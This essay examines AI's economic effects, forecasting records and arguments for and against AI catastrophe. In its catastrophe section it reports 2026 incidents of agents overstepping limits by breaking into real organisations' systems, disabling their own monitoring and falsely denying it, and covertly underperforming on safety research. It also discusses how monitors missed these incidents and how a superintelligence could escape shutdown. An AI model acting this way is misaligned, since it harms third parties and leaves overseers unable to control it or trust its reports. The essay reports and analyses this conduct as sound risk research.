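The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US tried to measure this missing hiring in a November 2026 report, which Axios covered in *1m+ missing jobs*. They estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. They attribute the gap to hiring that never took place and name AI as a possible cause.

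The estimate shows that something is wrong in white-collar hiring, but it is weak evidence about the cause. It assumes that the old trend would have continued, but firms that hired too many people during the pandemic, or that faced higher interest rates afterwards, might have cut back anyway. The timing also casts doubt on AI as the cause, because in April 2023 AI could do far less office work than it can now. Better evidence would come from comparing similar firms that did and did not adopt AI, or occupations that differ in how much of their work AI can do. Sarma and colleagues cite a Danish study that found little effect on the labour market up to early 2024, but that period came before most of the recent progress in AI.

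AI has so far affected growth mainly through companies' spending on it. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Much of the spending goes on imports, which do not add to GDP. Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

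Firms that adopt a major technology first spend time and money on retraining and reorganisation, so their measured productivity stays flat or falls before it rises. Economists call this pattern the *productivity J-curve*. The absence of a large gain in 2026 is therefore consistent with the early stage of a transformation, but also with AI mattering much less than its makers hope. It will take several more years of growth figures to tell which is happening.

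### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters now expect human-level AI much sooner than they did a few years ago. According to Sarma and colleagues, between surveys in 2022 and 2023 the median expert forecast moved 13 years earlier for machines that outperform people at every task, and 48 years earlier for the full automation of labour. In 2020, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus was about 2070. By early 2026 it was 2033, though the site's definition of AGI is easier to meet than the ones many experts use.

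Sarma and colleagues are more confident in the direction of these changes than in their timing. Nobody can yet check the accuracy of AGI forecasts, because AGI has not arrived. In an analysis of 95 earlier predictions, those by experts were indistinguishable from those by non-experts and from predictions that had already failed. Few independent teams have tried to reproduce the most influential models. Different methods may also produce similar forecasts because the forecasters know one another and share assumptions. A forecast of rapid progress can also help bring that progress about by attracting investment.

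Shorter-term forecasts are easier to score, and Todd scored some in October 2026. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and most of what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months. Almost everyone else expected too little.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
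| Length of software task AI completes 80 percent of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for both test scores were higher than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. The most cautious estimate of AI progress is therefore not necessarily the safest one to plan around.

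These misses are less independent than they look. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says he had expected something between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace lasted, and anyone who guessed that it would could have done well on most of these questions, perhaps without any special skill. Forecasters could also overestimate the pace. *AI 2027* predicted even faster progress, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

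Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, though they mostly underestimated what AI would be able to do. This favours the slow view for 2025 and 2026 but offers little guidance on how long the delay will last. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of AI's economic impact among the least reliable.

They recommend asking conditional questions instead. A finance ministry could ask what would happen to income tax revenue if AI could do most accounting by 2029 and firms adopted it at the present rate, then ask again with adoption three times as fast. The ministry would then know how much revenue depended on the speed of adoption, even if nobody could predict that speed.

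### Observations that would favour slow or fast diffusion

Several observations over the next few years could move a reasonable person towards one view or the other.

| What to watch | Favours slow diffusion | Favours fast diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Research agents given unpublished questions | Experts still reject their papers in 2028 | Experts accept the papers and build on them |
| Finished software | Releases and use stay far behind the growth in code | Releases and use catch up |
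| Automated code review | Faults build up and firms bring back human reviewers | Human review keeps shrinking and faults stay rare |
| Company profits | The share of firms reporting an effect stays near 37 percent | The share rises quickly, including outside computing |
| White-collar hiring | Hiring is equally weak where AI can do little of the work | Hiring is weakest in firms and occupations that use AI most |
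| National productivity | Growth stays near its recent average | Growth stays above 3 percent a year for several years |

Evidence from software should arrive before evidence from national productivity figures, which take years to interpret. Slow diffusion in software would be better evidence about other sectors than fast diffusion would. If AI writes nearly all code in 2028 but firms release little more software than before, diffusion will probably be slow in hospitals and courts too, where mistakes do more harm and rules are stricter. But even if software firms automate the whole process of making software, hospitals might take decades to follow.

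A government that waits for the evidence in the last row of the table will learn about fast diffusion after much of it has happened. Statistics agencies could shorten the delay by regularly asking firms which tasks they have handed to AI and whether a person still checks the results. Before any effect appeared in wages or GDP, the answers would show whether people were still the weak link.

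## How strong the case for catastrophe is

An AI system could do enormous harm before most firms had adopted it, so slow diffusion does not rule out a catastrophe. The argument for expecting one has four premises:

1. People build AI agents that far surpass them at planning, persuasion, hacking and other skills that bring power.
2. Some of these agents have goals that their makers did not intend.
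3. Those agents gain enough power to pursue their goals against people's wishes.
4. People fail to correct them in time.

If all four are true, people permanently lose control of their future and may die out.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning behind these premises. Premise 1 often relies on an intelligence explosion. Premise 2 relies on how hard it is to say exactly what we want. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Premise 3 relies on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. The same idea supports premise 4, because an agent with a task to finish has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change its goals.

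Swoboda and colleagues treat misuse, such as terrorists using AI to make a weapon, as a separate route to extinction, so refuting one of the four premises does nothing to show that AI is safe from misuse.

### Limits to runaway improvement

Some defenders of premise 1 expect self-improving AI to quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that they have not adequately supported their assumptions about growth. Good ideas usually become harder to find. By the 2010s, the chip industry needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same pace. More computing power can also bring only modest returns. Chess programs, for example, have needed many times more computing power for each fixed gain in playing strength.

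MacAskill and Moorhouse's growth equation already allows for discoveries getting harder, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that, for now, help from AI more than makes up for this. But a few months of progress at one company cannot show how long the acceleration will last. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which assesses philosophers' criticisms of the idea, concludes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change what AI can do quickly and in ways that matter for safety.

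The argument for catastrophe does not depend on an intelligence explosion, since premise 1 would still come true if AI took forty years to surpass people instead of two. Thorstad's objection weakens premise 4 more, because with slower progress people would have decades to notice unintended goals and learn how to correct them.

### Whether having goals leads to seeking power

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argue that people want to dominate others because evolution favoured that drive in social animals. AI has no such history, they say, so it can be intelligent without wanting power. For example, a chess program that can beat every human player does nothing to stop its owner from closing it.

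Believers in instrumental convergence can answer that their argument is about planning, not instinct. A chess program considers only moves on the board, but an agent that runs a company's accounts for months may have to plan for the possible loss of access to them. Keeping that access would then be part of doing the job well.

However, an agent won't necessarily pursue every useful subgoal. Seizing power is risky and takes effort, and an agent with a small task and a deadline has little to gain from it. Developers can also train agents to ask permission. Premise 3 therefore describes a tendency whose strength is unknown, though it is probably stronger in agents that developers reward for finishing long tasks despite obstacles.

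The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2022 that premises 1 and 2 use "intelligence" in different senses. In their view, an AI that surpassed people in general intelligence could reflect on its goals, so it might reject a monstrous one. An AI that is merely good at achieving whatever goal it has might keep that goal but never become powerful enough to threaten everyone. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

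The best reply is that understanding a value is different from sharing it. A fraudster may know exactly what victims care about and use that knowledge against them. An AI that reflected on its goals might change them, but nobody knows whether people would like the new ones.

### LeCun's safe designs

LeCun also rejects premise 2, because he thinks engineers can build safe goals into AI. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the results of possible actions, scores them, and chooses the actions with the best scores. Part of the scoring method is built in, and training cannot change it. LeCun has since argued that designers could add safety rules that the system must satisfy whenever it plans. For example, a household robot might have a rule against moving its arm quickly while holding a knife near people. He compares the task to making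 jet engines reliable, which engineers achieved through years of refinement.

The knife rule is fairly easy to write because sensors can measure speed and distance. A rule against deceiving people is much harder because the system would have to learn from examples what counts as deception. A planner that searches thousands of options for the one that scores best may find a deceptive plan that the rule fails to catch. The designers would then face Midas's problem with the safety rules instead of the goal.

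LeCun's claim is also about what developers could build. Leading companies have mostly built their agents on language models, which he has long considered a dead end. Even if his own design would be safe, premise 2 could still turn out to be true because companies chose a different one.

*Why They Disagree*, a study of arguments about AI risk on a popular podcast, traces disagreement over existential risk to a similar question. Some people think engineers can design a complex system to behave as they want, while others expect its behaviour to emerge in ways nobody planned. Swoboda and colleagues point out that Hinton and LeCun assess the danger so differently that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. This is a reason to distrust people on either side who are very confident.

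### Chances to intervene

A popular objection to premise 4 is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI can threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and lose the ability to shut it down.
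3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.

People can therefore prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions along the way. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice is simply not to build a malevolent, all-powerful computer. Others argue that an AI would want to preserve people if it relied on them for electricity and chips, just as people rely on plants for oxygen.

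Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after superintelligence offer little protection. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people into helping it, hack into facilities instead of waiting for access, and copy itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the decision whether to build such a system is a more promising checkpoint, but people would have to recognise the danger in advance and agree to hold back. New AI abilities have surprised developers before, and no leading company adopted the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at that institute.

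Much of this reply follows from the definition of superintelligence, since a system that is better than people at planning and persuasion will be hard for them to stop. The reply is weaker for the less capable systems that come first, whose failed attempts to escape could serve as a warning. There may be no warning if AI improves very quickly, or if an agent waits until it can succeed. The number of useful checkpoints therefore depends on how fast AI improves and how well tests reveal what an agent would do with more power.

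Swoboda and colleagues also consider two arguments that do not dispute any of the four premises. The first is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They find little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second is that AI is dangerous only because of human failings such as carelessness and malice, so it is enough to guard against those. They reply that any technological disaster involves some human failing if traced back far enough. To find out which failings matter most, researchers may have to study the extreme scenarios that, according to this argument, they should ignore.

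### Sceptics and worried experts in the same project

The two sides may disagree because they have never properly considered each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1 percent in the institute's 2022 tournament. The organisers chose 11 concerned participants whom they expected to put that risk above 10 percent, partly on the advice of staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, debated online and met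 an opponent every two weeks on a video call, where each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

A group of sceptics and a group concerned about AI risk forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no economy. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

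Arguments had little to do with even these small changes. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Both groups could summarise their opponents' arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the dispute.

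The strict definition of catastrophe explains only some of the gap. Many sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone, including people in remote places. But when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within five years, the median was still 1 percent among sceptics and 32 percent in the other group.

The groups did not differ much on whether powerful AI would arrive. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields of thought. This is close to premise 1, though weaker. A simple calculation shows how the rest of the argument could produce such different totals. A person who gives premise 1 a probability of 90 percent and each of the other three about 11 percent, assuming the earlier ones are true, arrives at the sceptics' figure:

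0.90 × 0.11 × 0.11 × 0.11 ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12 percent

Multiplying 88 percent for premise 1 by about 61 percent for each of the others gives the concerned group's 20 percent. The two groups' results differ by a factor of more than 160, although the probabilities for each disputed premise differ by a factor of less than six. The participants did not calculate their forecasts this way, and many in the concerned group would object to the method because they thought survival also required many things to go right.

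### What the sceptics expected after 2100

The groups were closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
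| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The figures are medians, so the periods do not add up to the total. The sceptics expected almost as much trouble as the concerned group, but expected most of it after 2100. The sceptics' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

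The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. Some important tasks would still need people, as self-driving cars had shown. Robots would lag behind software, and an AI would need physical abilities to gain power over the physical world. Society might also develop powerful AI but choose not to use it widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this outcome a 20 percent chance by 2100, while the median concerned participant gave it 4 percent.

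These results are less reassuring for planners than the 0.12 percent figure suggests. Several sceptics said even a 1 percent risk would be unacceptably high. Much of their optimism also depended on timing, and superforecasters have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, they expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts expected it in 2030. AI reached that standard in 2025. This error is a reason to doubt the sceptics' dates, but it does not show that they were wrong about whether AI would have dangerous goals.

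The project also had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show what forecasters or experts in general believe.

### The incidents of 2026

When the project took place, the evidence on premises 2 to 4 was mostly theoretical. Three kinds of incident in 2026 added evidence from real agents.

In the first kind, agents entered real computer systems during tests of their hacking skills. In July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic initially thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated.

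By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident and changed its explanation. Its researchers had replayed parts of the tests with different evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, carried on when given stronger evidence that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in a biased way that justified continuing, and had pursued its task recklessly. Another model had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, that model went ahead much less often.

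In the second kind, agents weakened the systems meant to monitor them. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes two cases in which OpenAI's agents treated routine instructions as permission to do this. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said the agents might have been too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

The third kind was covert underperformance. According to OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers described a coding task as safety research, and about 16 percent when they described a matching task as work on AI capabilities. It did not disclose that it was doing worse on the safety task. The gap was linked to the model's ethical doubts about some of the research, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring.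 OpenAI thought an open refusal would have been reasonable in many such cases.

### Engineering failures or confirmed warnings

People who see these as correctable engineering failures can point out that ordinary precautions were missing. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. The agents were trying to complete their assigned exercises, and the company found no sign that they coordinated, had other goals or tried to evade oversight. It searched about 481 million records of AI activity and found no other case as serious.

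There are also signs of improvement. In a simulated version of the worst incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, after a model failed in new ways, the company paused internal access to it, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The founders of Mechanize expect developers to make AI safe by fixing problems in this way.

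People who see the incidents as confirmation of the warnings can reply that the safeguards did not work well. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed how serious the problem was. One of its newer monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the covert underperformance, which grew during training. Neither company has identified an exact cause. The improvement in Anthropic's models is also hard to interpret, because the newer models took harmful action only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the repeated test.

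Each reading is stronger on some premises than others. For premise 1, the incidents show that agents can break into real systems, but not that they are better than people at planning or persuasion.

Premise 2 gets the most support. Nobody at these companies wanted agents that were reckless or secretly did poor work. The underperformance comes closest to showing an unintended goal, because the model seems to have acted on its own objections instead of its instructions. But doing worse work on certain tasks is still far from pursuing a hidden aim for years.

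The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Some agents gained access to other people's systems as a step towards finishing a task, which is the kind of behaviour instrumental convergence predicts. But Anthropic found no agent that sought access for any purpose beyond the exercise, and a more cautious agent with the same task might have stopped.

As for premise 4, people eventually found the faults and began to correct them, though sometimes months late. The agents were not trying to stop them, so the incidents don't show whether people could correct an agent that resisted and was more capable than they were.

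These incidents make it hard to argue that unintended behaviour is only a theoretical worry. But they do not show that an agent would seize power or that people could not stop it, and the case for catastrophe depends on both.

### What would move each side

Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how various events by 2030 would change their forecasts of existential catastrophe. At the start of the project, the median forecast was 0.1 percent among sceptics and 25 percent among concerned participants. The table gives each group's median probability for each event, followed by its median forecast of catastrophe if the event happens.

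| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| AI kills people in two separate events, the second worse than the first | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |
| Most superforecasters put extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
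| Leading alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| AI solves new mathematics problems | 20% | 0.12% | 10% | 20% |

The last row is a reason not to read too much into the mathematical results of 2026, impressive as they are. Neither group had expected such results to change its view of the danger very much. Faster economic growth would not have changed the view of the median member of either group at all.

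Sceptics wanted evidence of AI behaving dangerously in the real world, while concerned participants gave more weight to progress in alignment research. Each group also trusted its own experts. Sceptics, for instance, would not have changed their estimates if alignment researchers changed their minds, but would have raised them tenfold if superforecasters did.

Learning whether the event in the first row had happened would do the most to bring the groups together, but it would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average. Most of that narrowing would come if testers had found no such abilities by 2030, because the concerned group would then worry less. Anthropic's incidents do not meet the standard because, although the agents gained access to outside systems, the company did not report that any copied itself or evaded shutdown.

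Developers could produce more useful evidence by comparing how often agents misbehave in tests and in ordinary use. If both rates keep falling over several generations of more capable models, people worried about catastrophe should become more confident that developers can correct unintended goals. If misbehaviour disappears from tests but continues in ordinary use, sceptics should take seriously the possibility that agents are learning to recognise tests and that developers are losing one of their main chances to intervene.

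## Whether adaptation is needed if existential risk is set aside

Sceptics and concerned experts may never agree on how likely AI is to end humanity. A government can still plan if the measures it is considering are worth having for other reasons. Planners can check this by leaving existential risk out when they weigh each measure's costs and benefits.

### Removing the existential term

A policy's expected benefit splits into two parts, because some possible outcomes are existential catastrophes and the rest are not. Subtracting the cost gives the policy's value:

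value = *E* + *O* − *C*

Here *E* is the expected benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe, *O* is the expected benefit in all other outcomes, and *C* is the cost. Setting existential risk aside means setting *E* to zero. The case for a policy still holds if *O* alone clearly exceeds *C*. It is weaker if *O* justifies only a smaller version of the policy, and it fails if *O* is well below *C*.

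Suppose a cyber-defence programme uses resources worth 10 points, prevents 25 points of ordinary harm, and adds 15 points by making an AI takeover harder. Its net value is 30 points, or 15 if existential risk is set aside. Now suppose a halt to AI development forgoes 100 points of benefits, prevents 30 points of ordinary harm, and lowers the probability of extinction by 5 percentage points. If extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 points, that reduction is worth 500 points and the halt has a net value of 430, about fourteen times that of the cyber programme. If existential risk is set aside, the halt has a net value of −70, which makes it worse than doing nothing.

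With these invented numbers, lowering the probability of extinction by just 0.7 percentage points is enough for the halt to break even. This is why people debating a halt nearly always end up debating extinction, whereas they can debate cyber defence without doing so.

The test is stricter than some sceptics require, because someone who gives no weight to future generations would still count the deaths of people now alive, and so would keep part of *E*. Catastrophic risks that are not existential, such as an engineered pandemic that killed 100 million people, still count under *O*. Removing *E* can also make a policy look better. For example, wide access to powerful models is more attractive to someone who no longer worries that one of them will escape control.

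### The harms that remain

Job loss, concentration of wealth and power, misuse, and the erosion of shared knowledge can all happen without any AI system having goals of its own.

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, issued a statement on AI (Görgen, 2026, *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*). The blog post *We Must Act Now* reports that the signatories want government and industry to address AI's economic and social effects because they expect it to displace much of the workforce. That forecast does not depend on any view about extinction, though labour data do not yet confirm it.

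Automation can also shift income from workers to owners. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that earlier waves of technology reduced labour's share of national income. A smaller share need not make workers poorer. For example, if automation doubles an economy's output from 100 units to 200 and cuts workers' share from 60% to 50%, workers' income rises from 60 units to 100, while owners' income rises from 40 to 100. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, so a technology that lowered the share could raise pay. It also warns that democracy may suffer if workers own little of the capital. Planners therefore have to consider workers' political influence as well as their living standards.

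Misuse requires only a capable tool and a person who wants to do harm. If AI agents can break into real companies because somebody configured a test badly, criminals can use similar agents to attack a hospital.

Shared knowledge may erode because people need time to learn which sources to distrust. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that society took decades to become wary of spam, online radicalisation and crude propaganda bots. The paper expects AI to produce subtler versions of all three faster than people can learn to recognise them.

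### Wages in early industrial Britain

The Industrial Revolution did not threaten human extinction, and it eventually made Britain much richer. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90 percent and wages by 123 percent. Wages began to catch up only after 1840, by which time someone who had started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been seventy-five.

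Allen explains the delay in wage growth through investment. New machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled and capital's share of national income rose from about 20 percent to over 40 percent. Owners reinvested much of their profits. Once the country had built up the capital the new technology required, wages began to rise in line with productivity.

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, repeated the comparison with newer data and found a much smaller gap. Between 1770 and 1820, output per worker rose by 15.9 percent and real earnings by 11.6 percent. Labour's share of income rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860. Profits grew at the expense of landlords rather than workers.

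The two accounts differ partly because they use different prices. Allen adjusted wages for workers' cost of living, which is the right way to measure their living standards. But calculating labour's share of output requires adjusting wages for the prices of what the country produced. The choice matters because Britain's exports, such as cotton cloth, were quickly getting cheaper. Crafts concludes that economists who want a precedent for AI enriching owners at workers' expense must look elsewhere.

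That conclusion is probably right about income shares, but on Crafts's figures real earnings grew by only about 0.2 percent a year for fifty years, because productivity grew slowly. A technology that raised productivity faster might benefit workers more. Population growth had also tripled, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter, so industrialisation may have prevented a fall in wages. Other historians find larger gains, of 35 to 47 percent between 1780 and 1840. The British record is therefore weak evidence that AI will reduce labour's share, but better evidence that a transformative technology can take decades to improve ordinary people's lives.

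### Chinese import competition in the United States

When Chinese exports surged in the 1990s and 2000s, most economists expected the losses to American workers to be small and widely spread. They expected that if a furniture factory in North Carolina closed, its workers would find jobs in other industries or cities. *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) tested this by comparing local labour markets whose industries faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less.

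Import competition reduced the share of the working-age population employed in manufacturing by an estimated 1.54 percentage points between 2000 and 2019, which is 55 percent of the total fall. Overall employment fell by 86 percent as much, so for every 1,000 people of working age, about 15 fewer had factory jobs and about 13 fewer had any job. Few people moved away, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39.

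The surge in imports levelled off around 2010, but the damage was still visible in 2019. It was worst in places with few graduates and a narrow range of industries. The country as a whole gained slightly from the trade, but many areas appear to have become poorer in absolute terms, even after allowing for cheaper goods.

A later study, *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), followed individual workers. It found that the affected areas more than regained their lost jobs after 2010, but the displaced workers mostly did not share in the recovery. NBER's summary of the study, *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition* (2025), reports that moves into other sectors accounted for only 14 percent of the fall in manufacturing employment. Most of the new jobs went to people who had been children when the shock began and to immigrants in their first American job. By 2019,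 62 percent of net job growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs.

Critics of these findings stress that a comparison between regions shows which ones did worse, but not how many jobs the whole country lost. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research institute, argues that people have widely misunderstood the earlier research and used it to support populism. Autor, Dorn and Hanson acknowledge the limit of regional comparisons and say that few economists would treat their results as an argument for trade protection.

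The main lesson for planners is to track how displaced workers fare as well as the number of jobs in each region. A labour ministry that watched only job numbers would have seen a recovery while most of the displaced workers were still worse off. AI may also affect different people than Chinese competition did. Graduates helped a region recover from that competition, but *What is Work For?* notes that AI can affect both routine and non-routine office work, so a degree may offer less protection this time.

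### Losing influence without an AI revolt

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever rebelled. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters, consumers and strikers can steer these systems deliberately, but the need for human work also keeps the systems serving people when nobody is trying to steer them.

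In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Companies sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. States have depended on people too. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and motivated soldiers. Even harmful ideologies were limited, because a movement that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them.

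AI could remove these constraints one at a time. A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that does not. Firms that profit from automation can spend some of that profit to influence laws and public opinion. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens who pay little tax, and it can use AI to help police them.

Early signs might be falsely reassuring. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People might also grow richer for years while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and people could not afford necessities even though the economy appeared wealthy.

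Kulveit and colleagues call the end of this process an existential catastrophe because they expect the loss of influence to be permanent. Setting existential risk aside therefore excludes that end point but not the earlier stages, such as a government that neglects its unemployed citizens for twenty years.

Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, argues that governments that live on oil income have little incentive to look after their people, and gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples. Its claim that most citizens of these countries live in abject poverty is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. *Resolving the automation paradox* points out that Norway invests its large oil revenues in a fund that plausibly benefits most of its citizens. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that countries should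 build democratic institutions before the money arrives.

Critics doubt that everyone would lose influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that people would still own the capital after their wages disappeared. If AI systems earn no wages, all the income goes to human owners, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. It also argues that the leaders of the top states and companies would be few enough to coordinate, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. It estimates that people are about a tenth as likely to lose all influence to well-aligned AI as to suffer either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. *How to Count AIs* (2026) adds that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI.

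A defender of the theory, interviewed by the podcaster Wilbin, replies that legal ownership may not be enough. A small group of people might formally own an economy hundreds of times larger than today's without producing anything or making decisions about how it is run. The defender compares them to kings, who once owned almost everything and ended up as figureheads.

Which side is right matters less to a planner who has set existential risk aside. The critics accept that states could lose their reason to care about most citizens, and they expect power to pass to a small number of owners and officials. Citizens who lost all their influence would not be much better off if a few hundred other people kept theirs.

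Critics suggest waiting, since a gradual problem leaves time to respond. Waiting makes sense for problems that people can easily reverse, but it is riskier here because workers can strike for better terms only while employers still need them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in such scenarios every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody organises to stop the slide towards disaster. In reality, people respond to what they think is coming, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth decline less likely. But resistance could also bring serious conflict before AI is powerful enough to justify it, and a government would have to prepare for that too.

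### Why special plans may be unnecessary

In past economies, new work replaced the work that machines took over. When a task becomes cheaper, people often want more of it. Narayanan notes that cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and employed more tellers. Geoffrey Hinton predicted about a decade ago that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years, but there are now more of them. The number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation came close to human quality nearly a decade ago.

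This record is a good reason to doubt forecasts that the AI of 2026 will cause permanent mass unemployment. It is less helpful for predicting the effects of AI that can learn a new job as quickly as a person can, because such a system could do the new jobs too. Even if total employment holds up, the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones, as happened after the China shock. Narayanan, who is optimistic about employment, still says that "a lot of adaptation will be needed".

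Another argument is that ordinary institutions can handle the change. Countries already have unemployment insurance, competition authorities and courts, and a special programme for AI might only duplicate them. American experience with Chinese imports shows that having such institutions is not enough. Extra government payments replaced little of the lost income and came mostly through pensions and health care for older people. Autor and colleagues note that job losses were smaller in Germany and Switzerland, but they attribute this to strong growth in exports to China, not to better safety nets. The argument still supports repairing general institutions before creating new ones for AI.

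Plans can also protect those who are already powerful. Until 1846, Britain's Corn Laws restricted grain imports, which raised landowners' incomes and the price of workers' food. Some historians blame the laws for part of the slow growth in real wages, though Allen's model explains the slow growth without them. More recently, import tariffs appear to have done little to reduce unemployment in the American regions that lost factories. Similarly, a professional body could use worries about safety to keep cheap legal advice from AI off the market, and a large AI company could support rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. This objection applies most strongly to policies that restrict who may offer a service, and much less to those that give money or protection directly to people.

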